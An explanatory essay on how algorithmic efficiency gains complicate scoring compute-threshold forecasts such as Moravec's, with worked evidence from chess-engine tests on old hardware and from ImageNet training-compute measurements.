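# How algorithmic efficiency gains affect the scoring of compute-threshold forecasts, task by task

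## What does a forecast claim when it says a task needs a given amount of compute?

A compute-threshold forecast is a prediction that machines will match people at some task, such as playing chess or recognising speech, once they have a stated amount of computing power. The best-known come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He estimated how much calculation the human brain does, then charted the falling price of computers to project the year when they would match it. His book *Mind Children* (1988) put that year about four decades ahead.

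Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) summarises an interview in *New York* magazine in which Moravec, asked whether his 1988 forecast still held, said it was more or less on track. The interviewer, Dan Kagan-Kans, thought the forecast had hit its target even though Moravec's estimate of the brain was doubtful and computing power had grown unevenly. This is possible because the forecast has two parts, the compute the job needs and the date when that compute becomes cheap, and errors in the two can cancel. A correct date is therefore weak evidence about the compute figure, which has to be checked separately.

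### The basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation a program performs, measured as a total or a rate. If a program executes 2 billion instructions in two seconds, the total is 2 billion instructions and the rate is 1 billion per second.

Moravec expressed compute as a rate, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. The PDP-10, which AI laboratories used for most of their work in the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS.

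More recent work counts floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. For example, multiplying 2.5 × 10³ by 4 × 10² is one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Training compute is the total number of operations used once to produce a trained model, and running compute is the number the model uses each time it does the task. Training compute can be far larger. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training it takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a billion times the 10¹⁰ FLOP needed to classify one image.

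For chess there is a standard measure of performance, the Elo rating, a number for playing strength in which the difference *d* between two players predicts the score between them. The stronger player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec charts the best chess programs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997.

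An algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance on the same hardware. If an old program takes 8 billion instructions to read a page and a new one reads it equally well with 1 billion, the gain is eightfold.

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to reach his compute figure. Researchers understood the retina better than most of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs already performed similar functions. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reasoned as follows.

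1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in light across space (an edge) or over time (a motion).
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program spends about 100 instructions on one such detection.
4. Ten million times 100 is a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. That is the retina's equivalent.
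5. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Most of the risk is in the fifth step. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". His total had already changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls first estimating a trillion operations a second in the early 1970s, by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. By the mid-1980s he had scaled up the retina figure by number of neurons to get 10 trillion. For his 1998 book *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion, which is the 100 million MIPS above. Both of these later estimates used the same retina figure, so the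 tenfold difference came from the choice of what to scale by.

The range of defensible choices is wider than that. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his study, lists scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses (the connections between neurons) and energy use, with factors from a thousand to a million. Applied to Moravec's estimate for the retina, these factors give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain.

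Carlsmith also objects to the retina figure because a retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone. The upper end of that range matches Moravec's number for the entire brain, if a FLOP is treated as roughly comparable to an instruction. Carlsmith puts little weight on these figures, partly because the networks may use far more operations than the job requires. Still, both sides estimate the retina's compute from the amount a particular kind of program uses.

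Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would need 3.2 trillion instructions a second to match Deep Blue's speed. Moravec therefore rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

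The figure of 3 million MIPS is Deep Blue's search speed converted into the speed an ordinary computer would have needed to search as many positions with the typical programs of the day. No part of Deep Blue executed that many ordinary instructions; its general-purpose processors ran at about a thousand MIPS. A program that used fewer instructions per position, or played as well after searching fewer positions, would have had a lower rating for the same strength of play. Later programs have reached that strength with much less computing power.

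All these figures are for running compute, the rate of computation a finished program needs. Moravec knew that learning would need separate compute. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the training and then copy the results into many cheap machines. But he set no threshold for that stage. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, includes one on whether he would replace the retina extrapolation with an estimate based on training compute, data or algorithmic efficiency.

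### Scoring a forecast one task at a time

A single figure for the whole brain is hard to test before a machine can do everything a person can. Moravec's argument also has consequences for separate tasks, however. He compared human abilities to a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Growing computer power was a flood that would cover them in roughly that order. He also attached numbers to particular tasks:

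| Task | Compute | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a white line or spot | 1 MIPS | Working vision programs |
| Following a road | 100 MIPS | Long drives by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| Coarse three-dimensional awareness of surroundings | 1,000 MIPS | Several stereo-vision programs, one of them Moravec's |
| Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | 10,000 MIPS | Programs that took an hour or so at 10 MIPS |
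| Reading most printed and typewritten text | 10 MIPS | Programs of the late 1980s |
| Transcribing continuous speech, with a vocabulary of several thousand words | 15 MIPS, plus 100 MIPS of special circuitry | Sphinx II, a Carnegie Mellon program of 1992 |
| Chess at world-champion level | 3 million MIPS | Deep Blue |
| Everything a human brain does | 100 million MIPS | The retina, scaled up |

To score a forecast task by task, we take each entry in a list like this and compare the compute a successful system used with the compute the forecast implied. If the forecast implied 1,000 MIPS and the system used 4,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of four.

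A compute threshold has to specify both a level of performance and the time allowed. Sphinx II transcribed speech, but its transcripts were clearly worse than a human typist's. The programs that picked objects out of clutter already worked at 10 MIPS, but slowly, and the 10,000 MIPS in the table would cut an hour's run to about four seconds. The threshold also has to be tested on a different system from the one that supplied the number. The 3 million MIPS figure for chess came from Deep Blue, so Deep Blue's victory could not confirm that chess needs that much, and only another chess program could provide evidence.

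The larger difficulty is that the compute a task needs falls as methods improve, so it is unclear which year's requirement a forecast should be compared with. Suppose a forecast puts the threshold for a task at 1,000 MIPS. A program first matches people at the task in 2000, using 4,000 MIPS, and better methods then halve the requirement every two years. The forecast is four times too low if it is scored in 2000, exactly right in 2004, and four times too high in 2008, when the task needs only 250 MIPS. These scores differ only because of the date, since the forecast is the same and each measurement is correct.

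### Enough, least, or likely

Which of those dates is the right one depends on what the forecaster meant by "needs". There are at least three things to mean.

A forecast may claim that the stated amount of compute is enough, meaning that some program, perhaps one nobody has written yet, could do the task with it. Carlsmith set out to estimate such an amount for the brain, which he compares to the only known example of a brick bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough to build one, but you don't know the minimum. A single working system at or below the threshold would prove this kind of forecast right, and no later discovery could change that. Failure is much weaker evidence against it, because the hardware may be adequate and the program missing. Carlsmith makes this kind of claim when he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match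 the brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

A forecast can also mean that no program could do the task with less than the stated amount. One program that uses less compute refutes this claim, but no number of successes above the threshold can establish it. Each algorithmic efficiency gain shows that the previous best program used more than the minimum, but not how close the new one is to it. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required. His estimate of what is required is correspondingly loose. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times his other number.

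The forecaster may instead mean that researchers will probably find a program that works once they have about that much computing power. Whether they do also depends on what they already know and how hard they try. Moravec's evidence for the claim was historical. He wrote that from 1960 to 1990 the power available to individual AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS and the field made little progress. From 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. The pattern is suggestive, but methods were changing in the same years. Moravec describes text-reading programs moving from hand-built feature detectors to learning from examples as computers passed 100 MIPS. Faster machines may well have made the new methods practical, but we can't tell from this record how much of the progress either would have produced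 alone.

Moravec's wording supports all three readings. He wrote that 1,000 MIPS "will be adequate" for coarse spatial awareness, which means that this much compute is enough. In *Power and Presence* he rated animals and machines by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior", which is a minimum. He opened the 1998 paper by observing that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, which is a claim about what is likely.

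John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's doctoral adviser at Stanford, had distinguished these claims two decades earlier. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), his notes on a Moravec draft, he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could do it if programmed well enough, which puts the minimum compute needed at or below what he already had. But he accepted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. These views are consistent, because more hardware may be the quickest way to get there even if it is neither sufficient with present ideas nor strictly necessary.

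McCarthy also proposed a test. He calculated that, if Moravec's estimates were right, fully processing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points should take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, on the computer they had. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so it should have been possible to demonstrate a program that solved vision by brute force right away, even if it ran very slowly. The same reasoning applies to any task without a built-in deadline. A slow machine with enough memory can show that a program for the task works, so if nobody can show this even slowly, something besides speed is missing.

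In the invented case of the 1,000-MIPS threshold, the verdict on the forecast differs under each of the three readings. If it meant that 1,000 MIPS would be enough, it was correct, as a program proved in 2004. If it meant that the task needed at least 1,000 MIPS, it was wrong, because a 2008 program needed only 250. If it meant that success would become likely once 1,000 MIPS was available, it was too low by a factor of four, because the first success, in 2000, took 4,000 MIPS. One task is too few to tell whether that error came from a bad estimate or bad luck.

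## How much less compute does chess need for the same strength of play?

The decline in required compute is easiest to measure in chess, because players share the Elo rating scale and a chess program can run at almost any speed. A tester can therefore fix the strength of play and look for the least compute that produces it.

Chess programs, or engines, choose a move by searching through positions, or nodes, that could arise from the one on the board. The engine evaluates these positions and plays the move that does best against good replies. It plays better when it searches more nodes per move, and a faster computer can search more nodes in the same time.

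A tester can measure how a modern engine would have played on an old computer by knowing only how many nodes per second the engine would search on it. The tester runs the engine on a current machine, stops each search at the number of nodes the old machine could have searched per move, and plays a long series of games against opponents of known rating. The score gives an Elo rating for the new program on the old hardware. Repeating the test with progressively lower node limits shows where the rating drops to the level of interest. A fixed limit weakens the engine a little, because engines normally search for less time on easy moves and more on hard ones, so the test slightly overstates the compute needed.

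### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran this test and published it as *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang is a situation in which existing machines are fast enough for a task but nobody yet knows the algorithms that would do it on them. The engine was Stockfish 8, released in 2016 and among the strongest of its kind. It played 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines, which served to calibrate the ratings.

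Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at 2019 speeds. When slowed to 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz 486 processor, sold for desktop computers from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. On these figures, an ordinary PC could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if software as good as Stockfish 8 had existed.

hippke estimated that, compared with the engines people ran on PCs, the same strength of play needs 100 to 1,000 times less compute, a gain equal to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gain is smaller on machines as slow as the 386, according to hippke because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm.

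Engines built on neural networks cope less well with old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, the one hippke tried, reached about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 played equally well with about half the compute. Some old machines could not have held the network in memory at all. (The compute spent on training Leela doesn't enter into this comparison.)

The conversion from nodes to MIPS is weak because it assumes that an engine's speed rises in proportion to a processor's MIPS, and published benchmarks of Stockfish 9 suggest otherwise. In those benchmarks, a 150 MHz Pentium searches about 20 nodes per second for each MIPS and a recent AMD processor about 47. If a 486 resembles the Pentium, the requirement is closer to 160 MIPS than to 68. That error is larger than the 20 to 50% hippke allowed for, but small compared with a factor of 100. Memory is another uncertainty, because the engine was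 allowed a gigabyte throughout, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8 megabytes, as Vincent Lejeune (2020) recalled on the computer-chess forum TalkChess.

### The 2021 re-run and its date

The following year, hippke repeated the experiment and described the method more fully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, which ranks engines by their games against each other. That rating is for 40 moves in 15 minutes on an old Athlon processor, or 22.5 seconds and about 17.5 million nodes per move. hippke then had Stockfish play a copy of itself with half as much time, calculated the Elo difference from the score, and repeated the halving twelve times. In the table below, the second column is the first divided by 22.5 seconds.

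| Nodes per move | Nodes per second | Elo | Points lost in this halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 777,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 388,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 194,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 97,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 49,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 24,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 12,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 6,100 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 3,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,100 | 1,500 | 2716 | 86 |
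| 17,100 | 760 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 380 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 190 | 1903 | 335 |

The individual entries are noisy. The top rung rests on 100 games, and even if two thirds of those were draws, the standard error would be about 20 points, more than the measured difference of 14 points. The later rungs rest on up to 1,000 games and are still noisy. But overall, each halving of compute clearly reduces playing strength far more at the bottom than at the top.

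hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997, and that the PC engines of the day got there around 2006. The first date doesn't fit the post's own figures. Stockfish rates 2802 at 68,300 nodes per move, or about 3,000 nodes per second. The post lists measured speeds of 1,000 nodes per second for a 386 of 1989, 6,200 for a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 and 127,000 for a Pentium III of 1999. So the machine required is half as fast as the 1995 Pentium, and the Pentium itself should play at about 2980. Even a strict 2850 takes only some 83,000 nodes per move, or 3,700 per second. hippke does warn that before 2000 the matching of speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few, which may be where 1997 came from.

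The date also depends on the time allowed per move. Kasparov and Deep Blue had two hours for 40 moves, or three minutes a move, which is eight times the 22.5 seconds used above. With three minutes a move, searching 83,000 nodes per move requires only about 460 nodes per second, which is below the Intel 386's speed.

*Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (hammerklavier, 2017) provides a partial check by reporting Stockfish 6's speed on several real machines. The 75 MHz Pentium searched 6,200 to 7,400 nodes per second, in line with hippke's figure. A 133 MHz chip of the 486 class searched only 1,400 to 2,000, so a 100 MHz 486 would probably manage 1,000 to 1,500. By hippke's table, that speed gives a rating of about 2550 to 2700 at 22.5 seconds a move and about 3000 at three minutes. The original claim about the 486 therefore holds at three minutes a move, the tournament pace it was made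 for, but not at 22.5 seconds.

It is harder to know which rating on the CCRL list matches Kasparov's 2850. Elo differences predict results only among players rated in the same pool of games, and the engines on that list play other engines, not Kasparov. If his 2850 corresponds to 3050 on the list, Stockfish would need about 340,000 nodes per move, four times as many as it needs for a CCRL rating of 2850.

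The Stockfish developers' own estimate was even more cautious. When they released version 11, they thought it could match the human champion on a modern four-core processor while using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion takes three minutes a move, Stockfish gets 0.18 seconds. At the speed hippke gives for such processors, that is 1.4 million nodes, about 17 times the requirement in the table. A computer could search that many nodes in three minutes at 7,800 per second, roughly the speed of a mid-1990s Pentium. Both estimates therefore imply that a desktop computer older than Deep Blue's victory could match the champion at tournament pace. They are still only estimates, because no one has played Stockfish on a 1994 PC against a grandmaster of that class.

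### What a doubling of compute buys

Chess programmers often quote a single figure for the value of doubling an engine's speed, usually 60 or 70 Elo points. Older measurements agree with it quite well. In the 1970s Ken Thompson tested versions of his chess machine, Belle, that differed only in search depth by playing them against each other. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra level of depth added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Each level takes roughly six times the speed, so this is about 77 points per doubling. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) fitted a line through engines from 1957 to 2019 and found 242 points per tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling.

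Stockfish 8 gained between 14 and 335 points from a doubling. The two findings are compatible because the rule of thumb describes engines as people normally use them, with minutes to think on current hardware. Far outside that range, a single engine gains hundreds of points from a doubling when it can search very few nodes, but very little when it can already search many, partly because strong opponents make so few mistakes. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, the organisers' report, records that every game among the three leading engines at the event was a draw.

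The curve flattens at different points for different engines. Stockfish 8 fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million nodes per move, but Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, didn't until it passed 4 million. hippke suggested that an engine might do well on small compute budgets because developers test with very fast games, since they can't play thousands of long ones after every change to the code.

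A forecast about the best possible chess needs to specify the target rating more precisely than one about world-champion chess, because compute requirements rise more steeply at higher ratings. Near Kasparov's level, lowering the target by 50 points reduces the compute Stockfish 8 needs by less than a fifth. Near 3300, the same change reduces it by a factor of about six.

### Giving the old engine more compute

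In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed testing old and new engines on both old and new machines. Slowing a new engine down is half of that test. hippke tried the other half, running an old engine on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021).

In the first attempt, hippke played Rebel 6, from a line of programs among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't be used to measure the gap in strength. A program that scores no points could be 1,000 Elo points weaker or 2,000. Based on published ratings, hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games.

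A closer pair, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), gave a usable answer. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The compute needed for the same strength of play therefore halved five times in eight years, or about every 19 months. Over the same period, the speed of a good desktop processor running Stockfish rose from 10 million to 78 million nodes per second, a factor of about eight.

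hippke then asked how much of the Elo gap Stockfish 3 could close if it had that eightfold increase. It gained 189 points. Unfortunately there were two measurements of the gap. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which play new versions against old ones, it came to 631 points. On the CCRL list, where each version meets many different engines, it was 379.

A 631-point rating lead predicts a score of 97%, and a 379-point lead predicts 90%. Matches between versions of the same program exaggerate progress, probably because the two versions evaluate most positions the same way. The newer one misses little that the older one finds, and the few extra things it finds decide the game. An unrelated opponent has different weaknesses, so an improvement that always works against last year's Stockfish may not come up. The Stockfish team also chooses its changes by testing them against earlier versions,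 which favours changes that beat those versions in particular.

Converting Elo into compute can give badly wrong results here. At 70 points per doubling, a gap of 379 points corresponds to about 43 times the compute, and a gap of 631 points to about 500 times. The direct measurement was 32 times, which supports the smaller gap. The ladder in the re-run probably has the same flaw, since every rung is a match between two copies of Stockfish 8. If so, the slowed engine was stronger than the table shows, and champion-level chess needs even less compute than the table implies.

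### How much of the progress was hardware?

hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50% of the Elo progress over those eight years and that better algorithms explained the rest. These percentages come from dividing the 189 points gained from faster processors by the gaps of 631 and 379 points. This looks like a mistake, because both gaps come from games on equal hardware and so already measure software alone. The 189 points should be added to each gap to get the total progress, which makes the share due to compute 189 out of 568 (a third) or 189 out of 820 (a little under a quarter). In either case, the result covers only blitz games of 30 seconds or less. It also includes the effect of the small neural network that Stockfish adopted for judging positions in version 12, but the test did not count the network's training. hippke expected the result to hold in longer games and invited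 others to check.

Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that, across six fields including chess, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so software accounted for between a third and a half of the total. The best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and roughly half of that seemed due to hardware.

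Grace called the evidence for that split very noisy. In 2008, for example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list jumped just as the association moved to much faster machines and a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also rose sharply at around that time, so both the faster machines and the new engine contributed. AI Impacts' web page *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's overall estimate but attaches low confidence to it.

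Thompson and colleagues attributed far more of the progress to hardware. In their data, differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, which leaves 12% for everything else, including algorithms. But computing power and programming both improved fairly steadily from 1957 to 2019, so a fitted line can't separate their effects, and the 88% includes much of what better programs contributed. Comparisons on equal hardware avoid this problem. Grace cites one in which Rybka 4.1 rated 204 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. Stockfish 13 rated 379 points above Stockfish 3, also on equal hardware. That is a gain of 47 points a year, more than the average of 37.6 a year that Thompson and colleagues found from all causes. Their long-run average may still be right for the early decades, when programs could search few nodes and each doubling of speed raised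 ratings more.

### Measuring from Deep Blue

The gain looks much larger if Deep Blue is the starting point. In 2003 Kasparov drew a six-game match, 3–3, with the program Deep Junior, which ran on a general-purpose computer with a peak speed of about 15,000 MIPS. People usually compare this with 1.5 million MIPS for Deep Blue and conclude that chess algorithms became a hundred times more efficient in six years. (One version in circulation gives Deep Junior 150,000 MIPS and still arrives at a factor of 100, a slip of a decimal place.)

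The factor depends on how many ordinary instructions it would take to do the work of Deep Blue's special circuits. With Moravec's estimate of 3 million MIPS, the factor is 200. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, estimated that each position took up to 40,000 ordinary instructions, compared with Moravec's 16,000. Hsu also counted 480 chess chips in the 1997 machine, while Moravec counted 256. At 200 million positions per second, 40,000 instructions per position comes to 8 million MIPS, which raises the factor above 500. The two matches also do not prove that the machines were equally strong, since six games leave an uncertainty of a couple of hundred Elo points.

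Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, divided by hippke's 68 MIPS for Stockfish 8, implies a gain of about 44,000-fold, far more than the two to three orders of magnitude that hippke reported. The gains differ because they use different reference algorithms, the older methods that serve as baselines. hippke measured from the PC engines of the time, which already made better use of their hardware than Deep Blue did. IBM had built Deep Blue to win one match and could rely on speed to win it. According to the organisers' report on the 2022 championships, most programmers after 1997 wrote for laptops, where only better algorithms could give them an advantage, and their programs soon overtook Deep Blue.

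### Odds of a thousand to one

The most lopsided test is Roman Zhukov's, posted in the TalkChess thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020). He gave Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, more than a thousand times as much time as an April 2020 version of Stockfish on the same processor. Fruit searched 275 million nodes per move and Stockfish searched 187,000. Stockfish won 52 of the 100 games, drew 37 and lost 11, which puts it 151 Elo points ahead.

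Stockfish beat Fruit with a thousandth of the time, so the compute needed for play at this level must have fallen by a factor of more than 1,000 in those fifteen years. hippke had guessed that the factor would be below 1,000 on slow machines. Zhukov's and hippke's results are closer than those figures suggest. Zhukov labelled Fruit "2800+", so Stockfish at 187,000 nodes should rate 2950 or more, and hippke's table puts Stockfish 8 at about 3000 at that node count. Zhukov also noted that 187,000 nodes in three minutes is about 1,000 per second, the speed of a 386.

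A smaller trial four years earlier had a similar result. In Vinvin's thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* (2016), a member called bnemias described playing Stockfish 6, running on a small device at 5,000 nodes per second, against MChess, a leading program of 1991, running at 300,000. Stockfish scored 12.5 points out of 14.

In each of these tests Stockfish faced a single opponent, and 14 games can show little more than which side is stronger. Giving an old engine far more time also makes the winner look more efficient than it is, because the old engine wastes much of the extra time. Fruit's programmer, for example, had no reason to design it to search 275 million nodes per move.

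Zhukov's match was still the main evidence cited when TalkChess members argued over software progress in October 2025, in the thread *The future of computer chess* (2025). The chess programmer Christopher Whittington accepted that Stockfish would probably win on old hardware but objected to calling the difference algorithmic. He argued that many of its methods depend on large memories and very fast search, so earlier programmers could not have used them. A member called syzygy replied that the Stockfish of early 2020 would run well on a 2005 computer with 512 megabytes of memory and would easily beat the best engines of 2005.

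Syzygy is right on the narrow point. A 2005 PC could have run that Stockfish, so the improvement counts as algorithmic regardless of what made it possible. Whittington's objection is stronger for a comparison with 1994, when typical computers had a hundred times less memory.

When discussing whether anyone could have written Stockfish in 1994, syzygy conceded that hardware had helped by letting programmers play many fast games to evaluate each change. A test game that takes one minute on a machine searching 7.8 million nodes per second would have taken about 43 hours on one searching 3,000 nodes per second.

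## How much less compute does image recognition need for the same accuracy?

Researchers compare image-recognition programs by their accuracy on a shared set of test pictures. The best-known set is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. A program learns from 1.28 million of these photographs and then names the category of photographs it hasn't seen. In top-5 accuracy, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the program's five best guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess.

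Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published AlexNet in 2012. It did so much better on ImageNet than earlier programs that it set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. A neural network computes an answer from a picture through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs labelled pictures through it and corrects the weights slightly after each batch. Efficiency gains in image recognition can therefore reduce the compute needed to train a network as well as the compute needed to run it, while the chess tests covered only the compute needed to run a program.

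### Retraining AlexNet's successors

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy.

1. They trained a public re-implementation of AlexNet for 90 epochs. An epoch is one pass through all 1.28 million training pictures. The network reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%.
2. They trained later networks from scratch on the same pictures, mostly with public code and its recommended settings.
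3. For each network they noted the first epoch at which it matched AlexNet, and ignored the rest of the run.
4. They multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in an epoch and by the number of epochs.

If *f* is the number of operations needed to classify one picture and *n* is the number of epochs, then

$$\text{training compute} = 3 \times f \times 1{,}280{,}000 \times n$$

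We multiply by 3 because after each guess the program also works backwards through the network to find the corrections, which takes about twice as many operations as the guess. This factor cancels when we compare two networks.

AlexNet has *f* = 0.77 billion and *n* = 90, which comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network of 2019, has *f* = 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet after four epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵. That is 44 times less. (The paper lists its totals in "teraflop/s-days", which would make them 86 times larger. They fit the formula only as multiples of 10¹⁵ operations, so the ratios are safe but nobody should compare the printed totals with a threshold in FLOP.)

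A 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15 or 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report a figure of 16 months. Hardware that doubled in efficiency every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

Five networks held the record after AlexNet:

| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per picture | Gain over AlexNet |
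|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The gain comes from making fewer passes over the data and using less compute per pass. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per picture as AlexNet but needed only a small fraction of the passes. The ShuffleNets saved more by using 5.5 times less compute per pass. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes and about half the compute per pass, which together give the 44-fold reduction (22 × 2.0).

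These are the record holders, and many other networks did much worse. VGG-11, from 2014, ends up much more accurate than AlexNet but takes 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50, a 2015 network that became a standard comparison, needs only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, partly because it is larger than that accuracy requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, the compute it needed fell by another factor of 2.1. A tester who had tracked the most accurate network of each year would have concluded that the compute needed to match AlexNet had changed very little.

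Several inventions contributed to the gain. Batch normalisation rescales the values passing between layers, which keeps training stable. Its inventors reported a 14-fold saving in matching an earlier network's accuracy. Residual connections let a signal skip over layers, and sparse designs leave out many of the connections between neighbouring layers. EfficientNet also came out of an architecture search, in which a program tries many candidate designs. The 44-fold figure excludes the compute used in that search and covers only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown didn't try to calculate each invention's exact share of the gain. The contributions are hard to separate, because when they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, the network failed to learn at all.

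### How firm is the factor of 44?

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the remaining 28. Had its developers stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown point this out and say they saw no simple way to correct for it. EfficientNet-b0's training was also counted in whole epochs, so if it needed only slightly more than three epochs rather than the reported four, the gain would be close to 59-fold. The four-epoch figure came from the network's developers, who ran it with a shortened warm-up (an opening phase of small corrections).

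The choice of learning-rate schedule matters more. The learning rate sets the size of each correction to the weights. In the usual recipe it stays constant for 30 epochs and then drops tenfold, and many of the networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the drop. Hernandez and Brown made the rate fall smoothly instead, so the networks matched AlexNet sooner. This often raised their measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times, with almost no effect on their final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original schedule, and it probably had less to gain from a smooth one because its target was its own final accuracy. But someone could have made this small change in 2012, and without the smooth schedule the headline figure might have been well below 44.

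Some choices made the gain look smaller. The developers of the later networks had tuned them for accuracy at the end of a long training run, and Hernandez and Brown did little to retune them for fast learning early in training. Their copy of AlexNet also started from better weights than the original did.

The target is lower than AlexNet's published result of 83.0%. One possible reason is that Hernandez and Brown tested every network on a single central crop of each photograph, which not all of the original papers did. SqueezeNet, one of the networks they tested, reached 80.6%, which met the target but would have fallen short of 83.0%. Both the target and AlexNet's published result are below human accuracy, which, according to Hernandez and Brown, machines reached seven years after ImageNet's release in 2009. A forecast about matching people would therefore need to be scored at a higher accuracy.

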